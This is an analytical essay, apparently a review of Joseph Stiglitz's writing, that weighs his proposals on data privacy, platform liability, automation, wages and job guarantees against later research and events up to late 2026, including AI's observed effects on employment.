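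In October 2020, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), closed a three-year investigation with a letter to Parliament. It described Cambridge Analytica's methods as mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology", according to the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), which interprets the letter as clearing the company over both the Brexit referendum and the American election. But MediaPost's *Big Dada* says the ICO never examined the company's role in the American election, and Byline Times (2020) complained that the press had treated a letter of limited scope as an acquittal. The affair is good evidence that Facebook guarded its users' data badly, but it does little to show that psychological profiles can swing an election.

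### "Privacy is about power"

Stiglitz sums up his view of privacy in the sentence "Privacy is about power". He rejects the claim that only wrongdoers need to worry about it, arguing that anyone who holds enough information about a person can release a selected part that makes her look compromised. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept files for this reason and needed a vast network of spies to fill them. Companies can now easily assemble much larger files. Stiglitz isn't reassured that the files are in private hands, because he takes Edward Snowden's revelations to mean that the National Security Agency could get hold of them without difficulty.

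Stiglitz argues that owning their data would not give people that power, partly because they know too little about the risks of selling it. Most do not know what the law offers them after a leak. In 2017, thieves stole data on about 150 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting firm that had usually collected it without asking them. Equifax then required people to sign a waiver before they could find out whether they were affected.

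His other reason is that one person's sale of data can harm everyone else, which economists call a data externality. Suppose that Ann and Beth are alike in most ways, and each would need $10 to make up for a full loss of privacy. Once a company has Ann's data, it can predict most of what Beth will do, so Beth has little privacy left to protect and will sell her own data for $2. Ann expects Beth to sell, so she accepts $2 as well. The company pays $4 in total for information worth $12 to it, and the two women lose privacy they value at $20, even though each owned her data and sold it willingly.

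*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the externality lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much of it, and under some conditions shutting down the data market would make society better off. Competition among platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

Their work also weakens a common argument against privacy rules, that people must care little about privacy because they give it up so cheaply. One company head boasted to Stiglitz about how little he paid for valuable data. But as VoxEU's *Can we have too much data?* explains, the price people accept does not reveal what privacy is worth to them if others have already given away information about them. Data externalities can also be beneficial, as when one patient's records improve a stranger's treatment, so they justify restricting harmful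 uses better than restricting all sharing.

### From disclosure to shared data

Stiglitz lists possible rules without choosing among them. The mildest would require companies to publish their privacy and security policies, and would have someone check that these are accurate. A stricter rule would require "informed consent" for each use of a person's data. He finds such consent hard to define, since many Facebook users who thought they had chosen strong privacy settings were shocked by what happened to their data.

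Government could also set a minimum price for data. In the example of Ann and Beth, a minimum of $10 each would stop the sale, because the company would have to pay $20 for information worth $12 to it. A tax of more than $4 on each person's data would also stop it. Stiglitz suggests taxing the storage or use of data, and says the technology that collects data also makes it easy to tax. But neither measure would work well unless the government had some idea of the harm, and a uniform tax would fall on medical research as well as advertising.

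Other rules would restrict how companies keep and use data. Companies might have to delete personal data after a transaction, with exceptions such as a repeated grocery order. A review panel could require any firm that holds a lot of personal data to disclose how it uses the data, with severe penalties for lying. Companies might also have to store data only in aggregate or without names, so that researchers could study behavior but nobody could target individuals. Stiglitz admits in an endnote that removing names may not be enough, because a company with sufficiently detailed data can still identify people.

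Stiglitz's most radical option is to treat data as a public good and make companies share whatever they store. He has seen the harm that hoarding data can do in the case of Myriad, a genetics company that held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer. Myriad charged between $2,500 and $4,000 for a test and blocked a cheaper one from Yale, partly, he says, because it wanted the data. Stiglitz wrote an expert report against Myriad, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. Prices fell, but the ruling did not oblige Myriad to share the data it had collected.

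Sharing data, however, creates a conflict between Stiglitz's aims of weakening monopolies and protecting privacy. Newcomers could use the same data to compete, but people would then be exposed to more companies looking for ways to profit from what they know. He concludes that the solution will "almost surely" involve limits on how companies use data and how much of it they combine. These limits would protect privacy but give up some of the competition that shared data could bring.

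### Social media and free speech

To curb political manipulation, Stiglitz proposes that platforms verify their advertisers' identities, as banks must verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. He would also ban foreign-funded election advertising and make platforms disclose who paid for advertisements that look like news. He thinks identity checks alone, properly enforced, would have gone "a long way" toward stopping Russia's interference in American elections. Identity checks would not stop false stories that users spread without paid advertising. For these, he suggests delays that give fact-checkers time to work.

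He also wants platforms to bear some of the legal liability that newspapers do. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In the book, Stiglitz favors limited liability, enough to make platforms careful without bankrupting them. In his interview with The Markup, he called for repealing Section 230. In *AI, The Information Ecosystem, and the Economy*, Stiglitz (2025) extends the demand to AI companies, arguing that "algorithmic defamation is still defamation". As a further protection, he recommends independent, publicly funded media like those in Britain and Sweden.

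The main objection to liability is that platforms afraid of lawsuits would delete lawful posts along with unlawful ones, and people with expensive lawyers would decide what others can read. Stiglitz answers that free speech has always had limits, and cites the Supreme Court's remark in *Schenck v. United States* (1919) about crying fire in a crowded theater. The case is an awkward choice, because the Court was upholding the conviction of socialists for distributing leaflets against the draft, and in 1969 it adopted a test that protects speech much more. Liability also would not cover most political disinformation, since American law generally permits false statements about politics that defame nobody. The objection has much less force against identity checks for advertisers, which do not depend on an advertisement's content. By 2025, Stiglitz himself was warning that the right balance is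 "extraordinarily difficult" to find and that people abuse libel laws.

### The rules since 2019

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It also gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them. Stiglitz calls it an important first step but "far from sufficient".

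Later research identified a drawback of the GDPR that Stiglitz had not discussed. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites initially cut the number of outside technology firms they used by 15 percent. But they were more likely to drop small firms than large ones, so concentration among those firms rose by 17 percent. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the entry of new ones. Stiglitz had warned that sharing data to weaken monopolies could harm privacy, and these findings suggest that protecting privacy can also strengthen large companies.

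In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen parts of the regulation. Its "Digital Omnibus" would make it easier to train AI on personal data, and would exempt information from the rules when the company holding it cannot reasonably identify the person. Stiglitz's warning about removing names applies here, since the exemption depends on how hard it is to identify people. He also foresaw the pressure to compete with countries that have weaker rules, above all China. He advised America to join Europe in protecting privacy strongly and, if necessary, to find other ways to offset China's advantage.

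In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to explain how they help retailers set prices using personal data, a practice it calls surveillance pricing. Its staff published early findings in January 2025, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. The companies studied had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing stores, according to the FTC. The staff found tools that could use a shopper's location, purchases and mouse movements. Some tools change which products a customer sees instead of changing the price. For example, a site might show a new parent the more expensive baby thermometers first. Others target discounts, so a pharmacy could withhold an offer from regular customers who would buy anyway.

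The study shows that such tools exist, but not how much they raise prices. Some of the companies denied that their products set individual prices. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who voted against publication, accused the FTC of rushing to meet "a nakedly political deadline" before it had established any effect on prices. He became its chairman that month.

State governments have gone further. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Disclosure is the mildest kind of rule on Stiglitz's list, and shoppers who read the notice still do not know what anyone else paid. A California law in force since January 2026 addresses a different problem, collusion between competitors through shared pricing software.

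Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, though about twenty states have their own. Bipartisan bills failed in 2022 and 2024, largely because legislators disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, such as California's, and whether individuals should be able to sue.

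## Automation, wages and public action on jobs

Market power and personal data let technology companies take more from customers. In chapter 6, Stiglitz argues that AI may also reduce workers' earnings, and in chapter 9 he sets out what government should do about it.

### From cheaper machines to lower wages

Stiglitz's argument starts from labor-replacing innovation, new technology that lowers the demand for workers at a given wage. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 packers at $20 an hour, then buys robots and would employ only 70 at that wage. If pay stays the same, 30 people lose their jobs. If pay falls, the warehouse may keep some of them, but everyone earns less. This is why Stiglitz warns that even a return to full employment "may not be enough".

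Job losses can also spread because people without wages spend less, so other companies sell less and hire fewer workers. Stiglitz tells a story he admits is apocryphal, about a Ford executive who asked a union leader how he would get the factory's new robots to pay union dues, and the union leader asked in return how Ford would get them to buy cars.

The story leaves out the money Ford saves on wages, which its owners can spend or invest. Total spending falls only if the owners save more of it than the workers did and nobody borrows the extra savings to invest. A central bank would normally encourage such borrowing by cutting interest rates. Stiglitz answers that rate cuts can fail, as they did after 2008, when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut rates to zero and unemployment stayed high for years.

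Stiglitz adds that low interest rates make machines cheaper relative to workers, so companies aim their research at saving labor. In an endnote he grants that investment in machines creates jobs at first and removes them later. But the boom in AI investment began at about the same time as the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to above 5 percent in 2022 and 2023, so cheap borrowing was not essential to it.

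### Tools that help workers

Intelligence-assisting (IA) innovation makes workers more productive and can raise the demand for them. Whether a tool has this effect depends partly on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If software halves the hours a lawyer needs to write a will, the price may halve too. Lawyers then have more work if the number of people who want wills triples, but much less if it rises by only a tenth.

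Stiglitz says that much past innovation assisted workers, but he "wouldn't count on this continuing". His reasoning comes from a 2017 paper with the economist Anton Korinek, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They expect AI to help people in some jobs, such as those who use it to solve problems, but to substitute for labor overall. They build this judgment into some of their models rather than deriving it from them.

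They cite Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's warning that 47 percent of American jobs are at risk of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) put the figure at 9 percent, because they looked at the different tasks people do within an occupation and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate.

### Why the winners don't compensate the losers

Suppose new machines raise a country's output from 100 to 120 but cut labor's share from 60 percent to 40 percent. Total wages fall from 60 to 48. Other income, which goes to the owners of companies, land and patents, rises from 40 to 72.

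| | Before | After, no transfer | After, transfer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 48 | 68 |
| Other income | 40 | 72 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Any transfer between 12 and 32 from owners to workers, such as 20, leaves both groups better off than they were before the machines arrived. But no owner gains by making such a transfer, so a government has to do it.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that redistribution makes a transfer that insurance would make in an ideal market. People would buy the insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, to protect themselves against being on the losing side. Nobody sells such insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about a technology that does not exist yet, and partly because inventors know more about the risk than workers do.

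Taxes also have costs, including administration and lost investment. If these took a quarter of the 20, workers would receive 15 and end up with 63, still more than the original 60. But Korinek and Stiglitz concede that compensation could be too costly to carry out, and that workers would then be rational to oppose the technology. They therefore favor taxing things in fixed supply. If machines could do everyone's work, people could keep building more machines, and the gains would go to the owners of things in fixed supply. In chapter 9, Stiglitz cites the 19th-century economist Henry George, who wanted to tax away all the rent from land because land is there "whether taxed or not".

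### The farms before the Great Depression

Stiglitz thinks something similar may have happened in the years before the Great Depression, when new farming methods raised harvests and pushed down prices. Farmers worked harder to make up the loss, which produced more food and lowered prices again. Their land lost value too, so they could not afford to move to the cities, and they stopped buying cars and other city goods. City workers then lost income and bought less food. Net farm income fell by more than 70 percent between 1929 and 1932. In his account, the country escaped only when the Second World War led the government to move people to cities and train them for factory work.

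Stiglitz attributes this theory to "some", though his endnote cites two papers he coauthored. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the better-known, monetary explanation in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). They argued that the Federal Reserve turned a recession into a depression by letting banks fail and the money supply shrink by about a third. Prices fell across the economy, so the collapse in farm income after 1929 could be a result of the Depression as much as a cause. The fall in wheat prices of about 60 percent in the early 1920s fits Stiglitz's account better because it came before the Depression. But the recovery of European farms after the First World War could also help explain that fall, and the American economy grew through most of the decade despite its farm troubles.

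The recovery also began before the war. Christina Romer (1992) found that output grew by more than 8 percent a year between 1933 and 1937, which she credited mainly to a growing money supply. Yet unemployment was still above 14 percent in 1940 by the usual count. The history therefore gives more support to Stiglitz's point that workers can get stuck in a declining industry than to the idea that farm technology caused the Depression.

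### Have markets always created new jobs?

Optimists reply that people have feared machines for two centuries and that markets have always created new jobs. David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Optimists also pointed out that productivity was growing slowly in the 2010s, when it should have been growing quickly if machines were replacing many workers. Stiglitz cites Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, who thinks Facebook and Google matter less than electricity or indoor toilets did.

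Stiglitz cites the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion that it might one day cost less to produce a machine than to hire and train a person. Other machines would build these machines, which would not go on strike. Earlier machines left large areas of work that only people could do. New occupations help workers only if people can do the work more cheaply than machines.

Korinek and Stiglitz note that computers were widespread in the 1980s but did not raise measured productivity until the 1990s, after companies had reorganized around them. AI could follow the same pattern.

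Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) found that between 1947 and 1987, new tasks created work about as fast as automation removed it. Over the next 30 years, automation sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly. The optimists are right that the economy can replace lost work, but it had stopped replacing all of it well before modern AI.

### The program for full employment

Stiglitz wants the government to spend more or tax less whenever low interest rates are not enough to keep people in work. The extra spending need not increase the deficit. If the government takes $100 in tax from a rich household that would have saved $40 of it, and spends the $100 on teachers, total spending rises by $40 at first.

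The pandemic tested this policy on a large scale. Congress spent trillions of dollars, and unemployment fell from almost 15 percent in April 2020 to below 4 percent by the end of 2021, which showed that government can restore employment quickly when it has the political will. Inflation then passed 9 percent in 2022. Stiglitz mainly blamed broken supply chains and the war in Ukraine, while critics such as Lawrence Summers blamed the size of the spending.

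Stiglitz adds measures to raise ordinary incomes, because more spending does not determine who gets the gains. He would strengthen workers' bargaining power and weaken monopolies. He would also redesign patents and other intellectual property rights to share the benefits of inventions more widely, since most inventions build on government-funded research. Progressive taxes would pay for more teachers and more carers for the old, sick and disabled. If government hired these workers at decent wages, private employers would have to offer more too. This public hiring is his most practical idea for an economy with less routine work, because people need care whether or not the economy is short of demand.

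He also wants large retraining programs, because people who lose their jobs rarely have money for training and banks will lend it only at very high rates. He says the Scandinavian countries have created jobs as fast as they lost them, and blames the failure of programs elsewhere on poor design. But David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of programs for the unemployed and found average effects near zero in the first year, with clearer gains after two or three years. Retraining also requires someone to know which jobs will last. For example, AI now codes very well but has barely affected truck driving, so a truck driver who learned to code in 2019 would have moved into work more exposed to AI.

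Stiglitz would bring work to declining places, whereas some economists would let people move to where the jobs are. He objects that many parents rely on grandparents for child care, and that houses cost far more in growing cities. He contrasts Manchester, which rebuilt itself around education and culture with government help, with Detroit, which the United States "simply let go bankrupt". The two cities' histories differ too much for this comparison to show how much the policy achieved.

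Ordinary American unemployment insurance lasts 26 weeks in most states, so it doesn't protect people from long unemployment, which is the greater danger. Stiglitz would raise the payments, extend them and cover more people. Part of the money could be a loan that people repay according to their later income. Congress did much of this during the pandemic, when it added $600 a week and included the self-employed, but it let the changes lapse in 2021. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the think tank Equitable Growth published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about how fast jobs will disappear doesn't justify delaying help. That is a good argument for insurance, because insurance costs little if the losses never come.

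### A guaranteed job or a guaranteed income

If all this fails to produce full employment, Stiglitz would turn to the job guarantee. He sees plenty of work to do, such as repairing schools, cleaning up cities and looking after frail people. He grants that a universal basic income would reduce inequality and cut bureaucracy. Young people have told him that it would free them to help others or lead a spiritual life. He does not dismiss the idea, but he thinks most people need work as well as money.

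The costs differ too. As a rough illustration, paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million American adults would cost almost $3.2 trillion before the better-off paid some of it back in taxes. Employing five million people at $50,000 each, including materials and supervision, would cost $250 billion.

The best test of Stiglitz's claim about work is an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), who randomly offered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh a simple job, the same amount of money without work, or neither. The job improved mental health far more than the money did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay. The refugees had almost no other way to fill their days, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

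An Austrian experiment supports the same conclusion. From October 2020 until 2024, a pilot program in Marienthal, the subject of a famous study of unemployment in the 1930s, offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained in income, well-being and social status, and that long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, though the program employed only dozens of people.

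In trials, cash payments have changed how much people work only slightly, though critics expect them to cause idleness. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) followed 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with people who received $50 a month, they worked about 1.3 hours less a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people who received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 worked slightly more than others and felt better. Jobs were available in both countries, so the trials cannot show how a basic income would work after mass automation.

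Stiglitz cites India, which guaranteed rural households 100 days of unskilled manual work a year. He writes that about 50 million people a year used the scheme, that it raised rural wages, and that the United States can afford such a scheme if a poor country can. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) confirmed the effect on wages. They studied a reform that the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced first in randomly chosen areas to make the scheme pay workers more reliably. Earnings of households in the scheme rose by 14 percent, and 86 percent of the gain came from work outside the scheme, as private employers paid more and hired more people.

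Participating households typically got about 50 days of work, fewer than the guarantee promised. In December 2025, India's parliament voted to replace it. The new law guarantees 125 days, but it requires most states to pay 40 percent of the cost, fixes each state's budget in advance and allows a pause of up to 60 days in busy farming seasons. Stiglitz signed an open letter against the change. The episode weakens his argument that a job guarantee gives people lasting security, because it shows that a later government can cap the guarantee.

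Stiglitz's preference has gained support in the debate over AI. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, criticizes Silicon Valley for promoting basic income as a way to live with permanent joblessness. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) makes full employment the goal instead and applies the same criticism to newer plans for an "AI dividend".

Stiglitz's recent theory limits that goal. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering innovation toward helping workers brings larger benefits where the safety net is weak. But once labor has lost enough of its value, those benefits shrink and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. A job guarantee would then make sense mainly for the meaning and company that work gives people.

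### Radiologists, drivers and translators

Stiglitz wrote in 2019 that computers "can and are replacing radiologists". AI has become very good at reading scans, but radiologists have prospered. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients and other doctors, and faster readings lead doctors to order more scans. So far AI has assisted radiologists, in Stiglitz's sense of the word.

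He also reported that self-driving vehicles were expected to replace drivers "within a few years". Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune, and the company Aurora began driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025. But people still drive nearly all of America's trucks, so driving has changed much more slowly than he feared. The experts he cites expected machines to outperform human truck drivers by 2027, but their forecast doesn't cover how many drivers will have lost their jobs by then.

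Those experts were right about translation. By 2024, AI had passed their standard, which was an untrained person fluent in both languages. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs without machine translation. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers again in 2023, the researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047, instead of about 2061 as in the earlier survey.

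### What has happened to jobs

HRD America reported that unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000. The rate was 3.7 percent in September 2018, when Stiglitz described the country as finally near full employment. He thought that figure made the job market look better than it was, because only 70 percent of working-age Americans had jobs and some of them worked part-time only because they could not find full-time work. Still, 4.0 percent unemployment is hard to reconcile with machines replacing workers on a mass scale.

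Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, similarly wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford also sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", but expects AI to affect entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

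Studies conflict on whether AI is reducing employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no clear fall in total employment. But Statistics Canada found in November that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak market for beginners in general. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff, which would reconcile the American and French findings with low unemployment. The decline in hiring could instead be due to interest rates, which rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

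The income figures fit Stiglitz's argument better. Economists at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains have gone largely into profits while labor's share of national income has fallen (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). But labor's share was falling long before AI, so AI can explain only part of the decline.

A calm labor market today does not rule out trouble later. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that sixteen Nobel laureates were among the signers of a July 2026 statement that Brynjolfsson and Korinek helped organize. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster.

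### Stiglitz on AI in 2026

Stiglitz has become more hopeful about the long run. He told Fortune that he uses AI like a fast team of research assistants, and compared it to a microscope or telescope. He expects it to help teachers plan lessons and plumbers find a broken pipe, "but you still would need the plumber" (Gioino, 2026, *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI ‘reallocation’ era arrives*). In 2019 he wrote most about the threat to truck drivers and other low-skilled workers, but he now expects an especially large effect on routine office jobs.

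He is gloomier about the transition. The book says government could "easily" deal with job losses if it wanted to. In 2026 he said America lacks the institutions to move people into new work, and repeated the parallel with farmers in the Depression. He also complained to Gioino that the "tech bros" promoting AI want a smaller government, which would be less able to manage the change. Columbia Business School's *Joseph E. Stiglitz* lists an essay on his "progressive AI agenda" in the Financial Times that September. Hindustan Times' *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers* (2026) reports that he made the case for such an agenda in India in November.

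He also thinks AI investment is a bubble. Investors expect high profits, he told Gioino, but competition among American and Chinese companies could drive those profits to zero. A crash would then add to unemployment just as AI was displacing workers. This forecast is hard to reconcile with his fear in the book that a few technology companies will capture the gains from AI. If competition removed their profits, much of the gain would reach the public through lower prices, which would partly make up for workers' lost pay.
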